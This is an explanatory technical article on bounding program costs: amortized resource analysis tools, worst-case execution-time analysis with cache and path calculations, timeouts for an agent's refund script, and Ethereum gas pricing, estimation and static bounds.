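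Chu and colleagues had expected that failure. RaML+ bounded the other 20 of their 21 test programs, and their own hand analysis found all 20 bounds tight, including the constants. RaML could analyse only six of the 21. The researchers wrote the tests to exercise exceptions and effects, so the results are weak evidence of how often RaML+ would succeed on ordinary software.

### Faster inference with linear maps

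Cost-free types can make inference very slow. For example, suppose a function `half` keeps every second element of a list. If a list of ten elements has one credit on each of its 45 pairs, the five elements that remain can carry all 45 credits with the type L(1, 4), since 5 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 45. To prove this, the analyser has to type the recursive call, which receives a list of type L(2, 1). Typing that call requires typing another with L(4, 1), then another with L(6, 1), and so on without end.

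The established algorithm repeatedly infers new types for the function, using polynomials of lower degree each time, until no terms are left to account for. If a function calls itself in *b* places and the bound has degree *d*, this takes almost *bᵈ* rounds, and the number of rounds multiplies when functions call other functions.

*Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (Kahn, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents an analyser that looks instead for one rule that covers every case. For `half`, the rule is that an L(*a*, *b*) list becomes an L(2*a* + *b*, 4*b*) list. The analyser represents the rule as a matrix of unknowns and usually finds it by linear programming. The approach also works for exponential bounds, which the older algorithm cannot handle.

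Kahn and colleagues timed the new method against their own version of the older algorithm on generated chains of functions that call one another. In one of the largest cases that both could finish, the new method produced 631 constraints and solved them in 0.19 seconds, while the older one produced 27 million and took more than 40 hours. The chains were designed to be hard for the older algorithm, so the gap on ordinary code is probably smaller. On twelve common list functions, with bounds of up to degree 10, the new method took less than a second for each except merge sort, which took 2.6 seconds.

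The new method is faster, but its bounds can be looser. When a function returns one of two lists, depending on a condition, the result is guaranteed only the smaller of their credits per element. The minimum of two numbers isn't a linear rule, so the new method discards all the credit. Merging two lists causes a similar loss, which also affects merge sort. Kahn and colleagues recommend using both algorithms together, since the older one gives tighter bounds when it finishes.

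### Borrowed data and stored functions

Most AARA tools analyse functional languages, in which programs rarely change data in place. *Automatic Linear Resource Bound Analysis for Rust via Prophecy Potentials* (Lian and Wang, 2025) brings the method to Rust, a systems programming language. Rust lets a function borrow data, or access it temporarily, and the compiler ensures that no other code can use the data while the function is changing it. A function that borrows a list may use some of the list's credits or add new ones, so the list may have a different amount when the loan ends. The paper's tool, RaRust, represents that final amount as an unknown, and the solver finds its value along with the others.

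Lian and Wang tested RaRust on 26 short functions, the longest of them 29 lines. The analysis took 0.3 seconds. By their own check, all the bounds were correct, though some were loose. For a test function that duplicates every element of an *n*-element list, the resource bound is 11*n* + 1. Applying the function twice gives a bound of 33*n* + 2, because the second call receives a list twice as long.

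RaRust finds only linear bounds and does not support functions that capture variables from their surroundings. It also cannot analyse "unsafe" code, which bypasses Rust's memory checks. Standard components such as growable arrays use unsafe code internally. Lian and Wang suggest writing types for these components by hand, which the analysis would have to accept without checking. For example, a growable array with *len* elements and room for *cap* could have 4 · *len* − 2 · *cap* extra credits. When the array is full, *len* equals *cap*, so 2 · *len* credits remain. In their model, moving everything into a bigger array uses exactly that many.

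Functions that capture variables cause problems in functional languages too. Many programs supply a function's arguments one at a time. If `append` receives only *x*, it returns a new function that stores *x* and takes *y*. Creating this function has no cost in the cost model, but every call to it costs |*x*|. If the first call used the credits on *x*, none would remain for the second. Early versions of AARA therefore did not let functions capture variables that carry credit. Some later versions allow this but limit the number of calls, so a programmer who wants two calls must put two credits on each element of *x* in advance.

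*Dependently-Typed AARA* (Xu and Wang, 2026) removes the credits from the data. Instead, the type of the stored function includes a formula, length(*x*), for the credits that each call needs. A type that can refer to a program's values in this way is called a dependent type. Programs can then copy lists freely, because lists no longer carry credits, and one type for `append` works however many times the program calls the stored function. Xu and Wang prove the system sound, give worked examples, and discuss how far a computer could infer such types. The formulas are harder to infer than the plain numbers of ordinary AARA.

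### Certificates that a small program can check

Checking the amounts of credit takes only arithmetic, although finding them takes a solver. Suppose someone claims a bound of |*x*| for `append`, with *p* = 1 and every other amount equal to 0. A checker derives the constraints in the table above from the code and confirms that these amounts satisfy them. It would reject *p* = ½, because *p* must be at least 1 + *s*. It would accept *p* = 5, which gives a bound of 5|*x*|, so the amounts serve as a certificate that the bound is sound, but not that it is tight.

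Someone who receives a program with such a certificate doesn't need to trust its author, because the check is the same whether the numbers came from a solver with rounding errors, a stranger, or a language model. The receiver does have to trust the checker and the cost table, and must derive the constraints from the program itself.

The European project Mobile Resource Guarantees built a system of this kind between 2002 and 2005. Its compiler for the Camelot language used AARA to find a memory bound and included the annotated types in the compiled program. The receiving machine checked these types before running the code.

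Grodin and colleagues produce certificates in Calf, a formal language for writing programs and proving facts about their cost. Their algorithm takes a Calf program, finds the credits by linear programming, and outputs a bound with a proof. For insertion sort, it derives the bound *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The algorithm covers only a limited class of programs, which must work through their lists one element at a time.

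When the algorithm can't find a bound, a person can write the potential function and prove the inequality by hand. This works for splay trees, which are search trees that rearrange themselves with use. Their standard analysis stores about log₂ *n* credits at each node, where *n* is the size of the subtree below it, and potentials of this form are very hard to find automatically. Because both kinds of proof use the same language, a program can combine parts analysed by a computer with parts analysed by hand. Grodin and colleagues checked their central theorems in the proof assistant Agda.

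### What AARA cannot handle

AARA can find a bound only if its formulas can express one. Merge sort takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, but RaML+ has no logarithms, so the best bound it could give is quadratic. The squared-distance function stops at the end of the shorter vector, and no linear annotation can express the smaller of two lengths. RaML gives the length of the second vector as the bound, and RaML+ gives the length of the first. Both are sound, but if one vector has three coordinates and the other a million, one of the bounds is far too high to be useful. Chu and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping both bounds available and letting the solver choose between them at each call.

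Numbers are also difficult to handle, because AARA normally attaches credits to the parts of a data structure and a number has no parts. If a variable sets how many pages a script fetches, there is no list to hold the credits. Versions of AARA for imperative languages instead attach credits to the distance between two numbers. If a loop adds one to *x* on each pass until it reaches *y*, each pass shortens the distance by one and releases one credit, so the bound is *y* − *x*, or 0 if *x* starts above *y*.

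Circular data can defeat the method because AARA counts credit along every path through the data. In a doubly linked list, a program can go back and forth between two elements for ever, so there are infinitely many paths. If every step added credit, the total would be infinite. In 2006, Hofmann and Jost proposed giving each object several types with less and less credit, so that later steps along a path eventually add none. This makes inference much harder, because the analyser also has to work out how many types each object needs.

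Finally, a worst-case bound may be far above what a program usually uses. Suppose a program goes through a list, uses one unit of a resource on each element, and tosses a coin after each one to decide whether to continue. For a list of 100 elements, the worst case is 100 units, but the average is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is less than 2 however long the list is. (Hoffmann and Jost, who use this example, give the average as 1.) Extensions of AARA can bound the average by weighting the credits that each branch needs by the branch's probability. But a bound on the average does not limit any single run, and about one run in 32 of this program will use more than 5 units.

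## Worst-case execution-time analysis

On most processors, the time an instruction takes depends on what the processor did earlier, so a bound on steps does not translate directly into a bound on seconds. Reading a number from memory may take a few cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) or several hundred. WCET analysis therefore combines a program's machine code with a model of the chip that runs it.

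### Who needs guaranteed times

Control software in aircraft and cars consists of many tasks that share processors, so engineers need an upper bound on each task's execution time to show that all of them will meet their deadlines. The bounds should also be tight, because loose ones waste processor capacity and make the system more expensive (*ESBMC*, 2026).

*Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) studies one such task in Autoware, software for self-driving vehicles. The task locates the vehicle by matching each laser scan to a map. Scans arrive ten times a second, so each match must finish within 100 milliseconds. If a match takes longer, the vehicle must estimate its position from its own motion instead.

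Operating systems need guaranteed time bounds too. Gustafsson and Ermedahl, in *Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings*, describe five case studies, two of them on Enea OSE, an operating system for devices such as mobile phones and aircraft. They found 612 stretches of code in its kernel that run with interrupts switched off. The system can't respond to urgent events while this code runs, so a slow stretch can delay everything else.

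Programmers of these systems limit loops and recursion, as described in the first section. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that precision is also easily ruined by pointers that the analyser can't resolve and by memory allocated at run time. For example, if a call through a pointer could lead to any of ten functions, the analyser has to allow for the slowest.

### From machine code to loop bounds

Most WCET tools analyse the finished machine code because compilers rearrange loops and branches. The analyser also needs the address of each instruction to work out what is in the cache, and these addresses are available only in the finished program. aiT, a commercial tool from AbsInt, starts by reconstructing the control-flow graph from the machine code. The graph is made up of basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that the program can enter only at the first instruction and leave only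 at the last.

*LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) presents an open-source analyser that runs inside the compiler, which already has the control-flow graph, and then compares that graph with the finished program instruction by instruction. If the analyser can't match part of a function, it still gives a figure but labels it unsound.

The next stage, value analysis, computes the range of values each register and variable can hold at each point in the program. These ranges show which memory addresses an instruction can access and which branches can never run. They also help bound loops by showing where a loop's counter starts and stops, which gives the analyser a simple ranking function.

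If the tool can't find a limit on how many times a loop runs, the programmer has to supply one. For four system calls in Enea OSE, each only 78 to 143 instructions long, Gustafsson and Ermedahl's team had to write 10 to 33 annotations per call. Many loops in the kernel depended on data structures that change as the system runs, so finding their limits took a deep understanding of the code and discussions with its designers.

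### What must and what may be in the cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used parts of main memory, in units called lines. A fetch is a hit if the line is in the cache and a miss if the processor has to load it from slower memory. On the ESP32-C6, a cheap microcontroller that Hölscher and colleagues measured, an addition takes 1 cycle and a cache miss takes 347. The bound would be enormous if the analysis assumed that every fetch misses, but unsound if it assumed that they all hit.

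The analyser computes two sets of cache lines for each point in the program. The "must" set contains the lines that are in the cache whichever path the program took to reach that point. The "may" set contains the lines that are in the cache after at least one path. Suppose the cache starts empty and has room for every line loaded. One side of a branch loads lines A and B, and the other loads A and C. Where the two sides meet, the must set is {A} and the may set is {A, B, C}. A fetch of A is certain to hit, a fetch of D is certain to miss, and a fetch of B could hit or miss.

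Real caches fill up, so the analyser also tracks each line's age. In a cache that discards the least recently used line, a line's age is the number of other lines the program has used since it last used that one. The cache discards a line when its age reaches the number of lines the cache can hold.

A cache analysis can overcount misses in a loop unless it treats the first pass separately. Suppose a loop makes ten passes and its code fits in one cache line. The first pass loads the line and the other nine reuse it. The program can reach the start of the loop body either from outside, when the line is missing, or from the previous pass, when it is present. The must set keeps only lines that are present in both cases, so the analyser counts ten misses, or 3,470 cycles on the ESP32-C6. If it analyses the first pass separately from the rest, it counts one miss, or 347 cycles. Analysers separate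 calls to the same function from different places for the same reason.

Many processors also have a pipeline, which starts one instruction before the previous one has finished. A pipeline analysis tracks the pipeline's possible states and produces an upper bound on the execution time of each basic block. LLTA, which is designed only for simple microcontrollers, skips this stage and counts each instruction at the longest time that the team observed or the manufacturer documents.

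All these results depend on the model of the chip. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, manufacturers generally don't publish enough detail for anyone to check such a model fully. Hölscher and colleagues built theirs partly from their own measurements and warn that an error in it would silently affect every bound.

### The path calculation

Once the analyser has a time for each block and a limit for each loop, it finds the total time for the slowest path with an integer linear program. In this kind of problem, a solver chooses whole numbers that make a sum as large as possible while satisfying a set of linear constraints. Here, the whole numbers are how many times the program runs each block.

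Suppose a loop makes at most 10 passes, and each pass takes either a cheap branch of 5 cycles or an expensive one of 20. If the cheap branch runs *x* times and the expensive one *y* times, the problem is

maximise 5*x* + 20*y*, where *x* + *y* ≤ 10 and neither number is negative

The solver sets *y* to 10 and *x* to 0, so the bound is 200 cycles. Suppose we know that the 20-cycle branch runs at most three times, perhaps because it handles messages from a buffer that holds only three. If we add the constraint *y* ≤ 3, the solver sets *y* to 3 and *x* to 7, and the bound falls to 3 × 20 + 7 × 5 = 95 cycles.

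For a whole program, the main constraints require control to enter each block as often as it leaves. In an example from Wilhelm and colleagues, a loop makes up to 99 full passes, and each pass contains two two-way branches. There are therefore four routes through each pass and 4⁹⁹ paths in all, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹. The solver doesn't have to list these paths, because it needs only a count for each block and each arrow between blocks. The slowest pass takes 31 cycles and the final test of the loop condition takes 3, so the bound is 99 × 31 + 3 = 3,072 cycles.

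Extra facts about the program can lower this figure. In the example, the slower side of each branch takes 3 cycles more than the faster side. If the two slower sides can never run in the same pass, they run at most 99 times in total, and the bound falls by 99 × 3 = 297 cycles to 2,775. In a study of software for Volvo's articulated haulers (large dump trucks), Gustafsson and Ermedahl's team added 183 annotations to rule out impossible paths, which lowered the bounds for 13 tasks by 5–31%.

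Integer linear programs can take a very long time to solve, and the analyser can't safely use a solution below the maximum as the bound. Such a solution may correspond to a path faster than the slowest one, so the bound could be too low.

### Timing anomalies

On some processors, a cache miss can make the whole program finish sooner than a hit would. Researchers call this a timing anomaly. Because of it, an analyser that assumes a miss when it can't predict a fetch's outcome can give a bound that is too low.

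Wilhelm and colleagues give an example from the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which predicts which side of a branch will run and begins fetching instructions from it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards those instructions, but fetching them may already have pushed useful lines out of the cache. When the first of these fetches hits the cache, the processor continues down the wrong side and pushes out more useful lines, whereas a miss makes it wait, and the correct side is determined in the meantime.

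Suppose, for example, that each cache miss adds 10 cycles, and that a hit lets the processor continue down the wrong side of a branch and evict three lines that the program will soon need. The hit saves 10 cycles at first but adds 30 later, so an analyser that assumes a miss would produce a bound 20 cycles too low.

*A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies* (Reineke, Wachter and colleagues) describes another cause of anomalies on the same chip. The ColdFire's cache has an unusual rule for choosing which line to discard, so after a miss it sometimes holds a better selection of lines for the code that follows. Anomalies can also come from scheduling. If one instruction finishes early, a less important instruction may take a shared unit first and delay the instruction that everything else is waiting for.

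On processors with timing anomalies, the analyser may have to follow both possibilities whenever it is uncertain, so twenty uncertain fetches could produce over a million combinations. Anomalies also complicate testing, because testers cannot simply put the processor into its worst starting state before measuring.

Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* that even simple textbook pipelines have timing anomalies. They also studied amplification, a related effect in which a small delay causes a larger one. They examined SIC, a processor whose designers made its timing easier to predict by turning off branch prediction and handling memory requests in program order. They proved that a miss can't shorten a program's running time on SIC, but found that some forms of amplification remain.

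### Cores that share a cache

The tools that Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed analyse programs on a single processor. Most modern chips have several cores, which often share a cache, so a program on one core can evict data that a program on another core needs.

*Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) bounds this interference more precisely. Suppose a loop uses the same cache line 45 times while a program on another core makes three memory accesses that compete for the same space. The other program can cause a miss only if it has made a competing access since the line's last use, so its three accesses can cause at most three misses. An earlier method counted all 45 uses as possible misses. The new method takes into account the line's age and the number of accesses the other program makes. In the experiments, a shared-cache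 hit took 5 cycles and a miss took 100.

The new bounds were compared with those of the earlier method on 36 test programs. For 26 of these, another core could cause extra misses in the shared cache. The other ten either kept all their data in a private cache or always missed the shared cache anyway.

| Programs and cores | Average reduction in the interference bound | Average reduction in the WCET bound |
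|---|---|---|
| All 36 programs, 2 cores | 52.31% | 8.94% |
| The 26 affected programs, 2 cores | 72.43% | 12.38% |
| The 26 affected programs, average over 2 to 8 cores | 57.84% | 3.29% |
| The 26 affected programs, 8 cores | 66.95% | 4.13% |

The WCET bounds fell much less than the interference bounds because interference made up only part of each WCET bound. The figures compare one computed bound with another, so they don't show how close either bound is to the execution time on a real chip.

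The method also requires information about which programs can run on the other cores and what memory they use. It multiplies the number of extra misses by the time one miss takes and adds the result to the program's own execution time. This sum is unsafe if amplification can make a miss delay the program by more than the miss itself takes.

### Measurement and probability

Much of industry measures execution time instead of using static analysis. TUHH's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* describes the usual method, in which engineers run the program on representative inputs, take the longest time and add a margin of, say, 20%. Measuring requires no model of the chip and shows how long typical runs take. But tests can miss the worst case, so engineers can't be sure the margin is large enough.

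A margin added to measured times can also be too large. Volvo's developers had set their tasks' time limits this way, and Gustafsson and Ermedahl's team compared the limits for 13 tasks with aiT's best bounds. For 12 of the tasks, Volvo's limit was at least 38% higher than the bound. For the other task, it was lower than both the bound and the time on an emulator, a device that imitates the processor. That limit may have been too low, although the bound and the emulator's time could both have come from a path that never occurs in practice.

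Hybrid tools such as RapiTime time each block of code separately, then combine the longest times along the slowest path. The estimate can cover paths that no test followed from start to finish, but it can still be too low if the tests missed a block's slowest run.

Takano combined measurement with a proved bound on the number of comparisons. The Autoware task makes at most 31 passes over 2,000 points and on each pass compares each point with at most 64 pieces of the map, so it makes at most 3,968,000 comparisons. Takano constructed an input that reaches this bound. On that input, the original C++ program took up to 988.2 milliseconds and a Rust version took up to 588.1, while the deadline was 100. This test used settings and inputs that Autoware would not normally have. With the normal settings and realistic inputs, the slowest case that a search found took up to 193.0 milliseconds in C++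 and 65.8 in Rust.

Another part of the work bound is much looser. It allows 25.9 billion steps through the tree that stores the map, but Takano's test inputs needed at most about 12 million. Takano doesn't claim a hard limit on time in either language, because the work bound leaves out delays from the cache and the operating system.

Probabilistic methods estimate how likely a very long run is. They usually fit a curve to the longest measured times and extend it beyond them. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a radar system that works out how people are standing or moving. From 10,000 runs in each mode, the paper estimates the time that only one run in a million would exceed. This was 0.4–1.3 milliseconds above a simpler limit, set 5% above the time that 99.9% of runs stayed within. The paper states that its figures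 do not prove that longer runs are impossible.

*From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) notes that probabilistic methods are much less pessimistic than static analysis but depend on careful assumptions about the hardware and the conditions of each run. For example, if a backup slows the machine every night but all the measurements are from the daytime, a curve fitted to them can't account for the backup. Takano's rule was to report an extrapolation only if the measurements passed a test for independence and the curve fitted them well.

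Gustafsson and Ermedahl consider measurement sufficient for systems that can tolerate an occasional overrun, and recommend static analysis where a safe bound is essential. They also suggest combining the two. Static analysis can identify the slowest path, and engineers can then look for an input that triggers that path and time the program on it.

### How close the bounds come

Gustafsson and Ermedahl's article includes some of the case studies mentioned in the first section, where bounds were mostly 5–15% above measured times. Its case studies show that the gap depends heavily on whether the measurement and the analysis followed the same path.

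| Code | How the team measured it | How far the bound was above the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt routines in a welding system | oscilloscope | 4–8% |
| A more complex routine in the same system | oscilloscope | 19–117% |
| Welding code, with aiT restricted to the measured path | logic analyser | 3–8%, or 1–5% with extra facts about memory |
| 13 tasks in Volvo haulers | emulator forced onto aiT's slowest path | 4–33% |

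The team couldn't explain the gap of up to 117%, because the oscilloscope didn't show which path the program had taken.

These processors had no caches. Caches make tight bounds harder to find, and misses take more cycles than they once did. Wilhelm and colleagues compare a 1995 study, in which a miss took 4 cycles and bounds were 20–30% too high, with a 2005 study, in which a miss took 60 to 200 cycles and bounds were 30–50% too high. They regard the later result as great progress, because each cache hit that the analysis could not prove added many more cycles to the bound.

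LLTA's results on the ESP32-C6 vary far more. It reported sound bounds for 36 small benchmark programs, all above the measured times. For 16 programs the bound was less than twice the longest measurement, and the closest was 12% above it. For a quicksort program, however, the bound was 1,185,475 cycles, more than 350 times the longest run of 3,232 cycles. Each program ran on only one input, so easy inputs may explain part of the gap.

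On a second chip, LLTA labelled eight of its bounds unsound because the programs call library routines that it could not analyse there. Five of the eight were lower than the measured time. The least accurate of these was 527,119 cycles for a program that took nearly 945 million, and the label was the only sign that the bound was wrong.

### Scripts that wait for remote services

An agent's script on a cloud server breaks most of the assumptions behind WCET analysis:

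| What the analysis assumes | What usually happens on a cloud server |
|---|---|
| The processor is known | The provider chooses the machine, and other customers' programs may share its caches |
| The machine code is fixed | An interpreter runs the script, or a compiler produces machine code during the run |
| Nothing interrupts the program | The operating system pauses the script to run other programs, and the provider can pause the whole virtual machine |

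Some tools do not need a detailed model of the chip. *FreeSBee* (2026) uses one called TimingProfiler, which assumes a generic processor with a simple pipeline and caches. TimingProfiler is useful for comparing versions of a program, but its figures are not safe bounds for a particular machine.

To get steady timings on an ordinary Linux computer, Takano reserved a core for the test, moved nearly all interrupts to other cores, switched off the second hardware thread on the reserved core and fixed the clock speed. Cloud customers can rarely do all of this.

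These details hardly matter for the refund script, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for replies. A model of the shop's server can't predict the longest time a payment service will take to answer, but a timeout can limit the wait. The path calculation then works as before, with timeouts in place of block times.

Suppose each attempt times out after 10 seconds and the script waits 2 seconds between attempts. A call with three attempts takes at most 3 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 34 seconds. Each of the 200 complaints needs at most three calls, so the script makes at most 600 calls and takes at most 20,400 seconds, or 5 hours and 40 minutes. If the script also stops issuing refunds after 50 complaints, it makes at most 450 calls, and the bound falls to 4 hours and 15 minutes. The bound falls for the same reason as in the loop whose slow branch could run only three times.

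The bound is far above a typical run time. If every call succeeds within a second on the first attempt, 600 calls take at most ten minutes. Shorter timeouts would lower the bound, but they would also cut off more calls that were about to succeed.

The timeout must cover the whole attempt. In the Python library Requests, the timeout limits the wait for a connection and the gaps between pieces of data, but not the total time. A service that sends a few characters every 9 seconds could keep a call with a 10-second timeout open indefinitely. This matters for language models, which often send their answers piece by piece. To limit the total time, the programmer needs a separate timer that starts with the attempt and ends it after 10 seconds, even if data is still arriving.

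A timeout also ends only the script's wait, so the remote service may keep working and charge for the result, or still pay the refund. The script can act on a timeout only while it is running, so if the provider pauses the virtual machine for an hour, the run can finish an hour late.

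## Gas on Ethereum and how its use is bounded

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain together. It also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold and transfer its currency, ether. Every computer that checks the record repeats every call to a contract, so an endless loop could stall them all. Ethereum prevents this by charging for each instruction in units called gas. Gas use is easier to bound than running time, because published rules set each instruction's price, and that price does not depend on the chip that runs it.

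### How a transaction pays for its computation

A user calls a contract by sending a transaction with a gas limit, which is the most gas the call may use. According to *Demystification and Near-perfect Estimation of Minimum Gas Limit and Gas Used* (Cabral, Antonino and Sampaio, 2025), the sender pays for the whole limit in advance. The network then deducts a flat charge of 21,000 gas, plus a charge for any data in the transaction, and the rest pays for the contract's instructions. For example, an addition costs 3 gas, and a jump to another part of the program costs 8.

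A meter subtracts the gas each instruction uses as the contract runs. Suppose 10,000 gas remains and the contract reads a number from its storage and adds 1 to it. Two setup instructions use 3 gas each, reading the number uses 2,100 and the addition uses 3, which leaves 7,891.

If the gas runs out, the contract stops and the network reverses every change that the transaction made. The sender still pays for the full limit, because the computers have already done the work. A contract can also be programmed to stop early, for example when an input fails a check. The network then reverses the changes but returns the unused gas. The reversal is an advantage over a spending limit on an ordinary script, which could stop the refund script after it has paid only half of the customers.

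The fee is the gas used multiplied by a market price per unit of gas. Most of this price is usually a base fee, which the protocol raises or lowers by up to an eighth with each block (a batch of transactions processed together), depending on demand. Senders can add a tip and set a maximum price per unit. A transaction that uses 50,000 gas at 2 billionths of an ether per unit costs 0.0001 ether, or 23 cents if an ether is worth $2,300.

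The gas limit multiplied by the maximum price therefore caps the fee, whatever the contract does. It does not cap the ether that the contract pays out, so if a contract made the shop's $50 refunds, the gas limit would not restrict their size.

### How attackers exploited wrong prices in 2016

Gas protects the network only if its prices reflect the real work. In September 2016, attackers exploited EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that returns the size of another contract's code. It cost only 20 gas, although it could make every computer on the network read from its disk. The attackers' transactions ran it about 50,000 times per block, for a total of about 1 million gas. This was well within the block's limit at the time, but some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to process, while new blocks normally arrived about every 14 seconds.

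An upgrade in October raised the gas required for each use to 700. At that rate, 50,000 uses would have required 35 million gas, about seven times the block limit. Attackers also used SUICIDE, an instruction that required no gas, to add about 19 million empty accounts to Ethereum's records. Removing them took another upgrade, in November.

All these transactions paid their fees in full and stayed within their gas limits. A static analyser could have proved a correct gas bound for each of them and given no warning of the attack, because the mistake was in how much gas Ethereum charged for certain operations.

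### Current limits and planned price changes

Since the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, a transaction's gas limit has been capped at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Before that, one transaction could use all the gas in a block, which was 60 million according to the security firm Sigma Prime. Wahrstätter (2025), in *Fusaka Update*, explains that such large transactions made it easier to overload the network and prevented computers from processing transactions in parallel. The *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 2025) found only 96,564 transactions above the new cap among about 252 million, or 0.04%, and 19% of those had set a higher limit than they needed.

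The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, changes how much gas operations cost. Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026) describes a separate kind of gas for operations that add to Ethereum's permanent records, such as creating an account or storing a new value. *EIP-8037*, by Silva, Dietrichs and colleagues, explains that the records would otherwise grow too fast as blocks get bigger. According to Reth's *Module eip8037*, part of the documentation for a program that runs the Ethereum protocol, each new byte will cost 1,530 gas, so adding 100 bytes will cost 153,000 gas. The designers calculated this price for blocks of 150 million gas, so it may change. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal provides for recalculating it when blocks grow beyond that.

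Once Glamsterdam makes this change, a plain transfer of ether will use 21,000 gas only if the receiving account already exists. Many programs rely on the current rule that every plain transfer uses that amount. The Ethereum Foundation warns that wallets and other tools with a fixed gas limit will stop working until their developers update them.

Contracts are harder to update than wallets because most are permanent once they are on the blockchain. Glamsterdam went live on one test network, Sepolia, on 6 October 2026. Four days before it was due on a second, Hoodi, the Ethereum Foundation announced a postponement in its *Protocol Announcements*. *Ethereum Pauses Glamsterdam Test Over Contract Compatibility* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers had warned that existing contracts might behave differently when they run out of gas. The new rules could affect up to 15,000 contracts, according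 to *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* (Brooks, 2026). *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the Hoodi launch is now due on 15 December with the new prices unchanged. In late November, the main network still had no launch date.

### Why a simulated cost can be wrong

The sender of a transaction must choose a gas limit. Wallets usually suggest one by running the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current data. A standard function, `eth_estimateGas`, repeats this simulation with different limits, using binary search to find the smallest one that works.

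A gas estimate from a simulation is a forecast, because other transactions may change the data before this one runs. For example, a contract may loop over a list that has ten entries during the simulation. If someone else adds an eleventh entry first, the gas limit may be too low, in which case the sender loses the fee. Adding a margin to the limit helps, but the simulation can't determine how large the margin needs to be.

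The simulation also has to distinguish the gas that a transaction uses from the smallest limit that lets it finish. Cabral and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse the two. For example, when a contract sets a stored number to zero, it frees space, and the sender gets 4,800 gas back at the end. The transaction still needs that gas while it runs, so the limit must be 4,800 higher than the gas the sender eventually pays for.

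Some instructions also require gas that they do not use. Writing to storage fails unless more than 2,300 gas remains, even if the write and everything after it cost only 115. The limit must then be 2,301 − 115 = 2,186 higher than the total cost. (Cabral and colleagues give 2,286, which appears to be a slip.)

The search for the smallest limit can also fail. It assumes that if one limit is enough, any higher limit will work, but a contract can break this assumption by behaving differently depending on how much gas remains, though such contracts are unusual. Cabral and colleagues wrote one that stops if it has between 30,000 and 20 million gas left. It works with a limit of 21,275, but the search returned 20,021,255, which exceeds the current cap.

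To measure accuracy, the researchers took the first transaction in each block from a period in 2022 and kept only successful calls to contracts, which left 38,174 transactions. They estimated the minimum gas limit for each one from older versions of the blockchain's data, then compared that estimate with one from the data just before the transaction ran. They separated calls that use instructions such as reading the current time, the block number or the remaining gas, because the gas these calls use is more likely to change.

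| Age of the data | Other calls: median error | Other calls: mean error | Calls that use such instructions: median error | Calls that use such instructions: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks | 0% | 0.81% | 0% | 7.65% |
| 20 blocks | 0% | 1.07% | 0.01% | 8.5% |
| 100 blocks | 0% | 2.04% | 0.55% | 9.3% |

Blocks now arrive every 12 seconds, so data that is ten blocks old is two minutes old. At that age, at least half of the estimates in each group were almost exactly right. Simulation also did much better than estimating from the last ten calls to the same function, which at best had a median error of about 15% on the calls that use such instructions.

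Cabral and colleagues call the simulated estimates "near-perfect", which fits the typical case but not the mean. The calls with a mean error of 7.65% come from the larger group, which made up 87% of the sample. Their median error was zero, so a minority of estimates must have been far off, and those are the ones that matter to someone setting a limit. The figures also exclude every transaction that any method failed to estimate. In the larger group, only 16,092 of 33,299 transactions remained in the ten-block comparison.

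### From bytecode to a gas formula

A bound, unlike an estimate, must hold for any data the transaction reads when it runs. The compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for Ethereum contracts, gives a bound only if a function's gas use is constant, and otherwise reports infinity. *Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018) presents GASTAP, which gives bounds as formulas based on the sizes of a function's inputs and of the data that the contract stores.

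GASTAP analyses a contract's bytecode, because gas prices apply to bytecode instructions and because the compiler adds loops that the programmer can't see. Albert, Correas and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Don’t Run on Fumes*:

```
function f(values):
    delete data                 # data is a list in storage
    for each v in values:
        add v to data
```

The source code shows one loop, but the bytecode has three. One copies `values` into memory, and another clears the old list element by element. For *v* new values and *d* old ones, GASTAP's bound is

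5,768 + 3*v* + 5,057*d* + 40,451*v*

With 10 new values and 100 old ones, the bound is 5,768 + 30 + 505,700 + 404,510 = 916,008 gas. More than half of this comes from `delete data`, even though that line doesn't look like a loop.

GASTAP first builds the control-flow graph. This is harder than for most languages because a jump instruction in Ethereum's bytecode does not contain its destination. The contract puts the destination on the stack, sometimes long before the jump, so GASTAP has to track these addresses through the program. It also makes a separate copy of a shared function's blocks for each place that calls it, so that every call returns to the right place.

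GASTAP then follows the steps that COSTA uses for Java, with the same solver, PUBS. Most instructions use a fixed amount of gas. If an instruction has two possible amounts, GASTAP assumes the higher one, and if the amount depends on a value, GASTAP uses a formula. For example, raising a number to a power uses more gas when the exponent is longer.

Temporary memory needs a separate calculation because the charge depends on the highest position the contract uses. Reaching position *a* costs 3*a* + *a*²/512 gas, rounded down, so reaching position 1,000 costs 4,953 gas. Using a lower position afterwards adds nothing to this charge. GASTAP therefore looks for the highest position that any instruction could reach, much as COSTA looks for peak memory use.

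### The lottery that could get stuck

The contracts Albert and colleagues analysed in 2018 include a lottery called EthereumPot. Its function `findWinner` goes through a list of ticket entries until it finds the winning one. GASTAP's bound for *n* entries is 1,555 + 779*n* gas for instructions plus 15 for memory, or 79,470 gas for 100 entries. The function uses less gas if the winner is near the start of the list.

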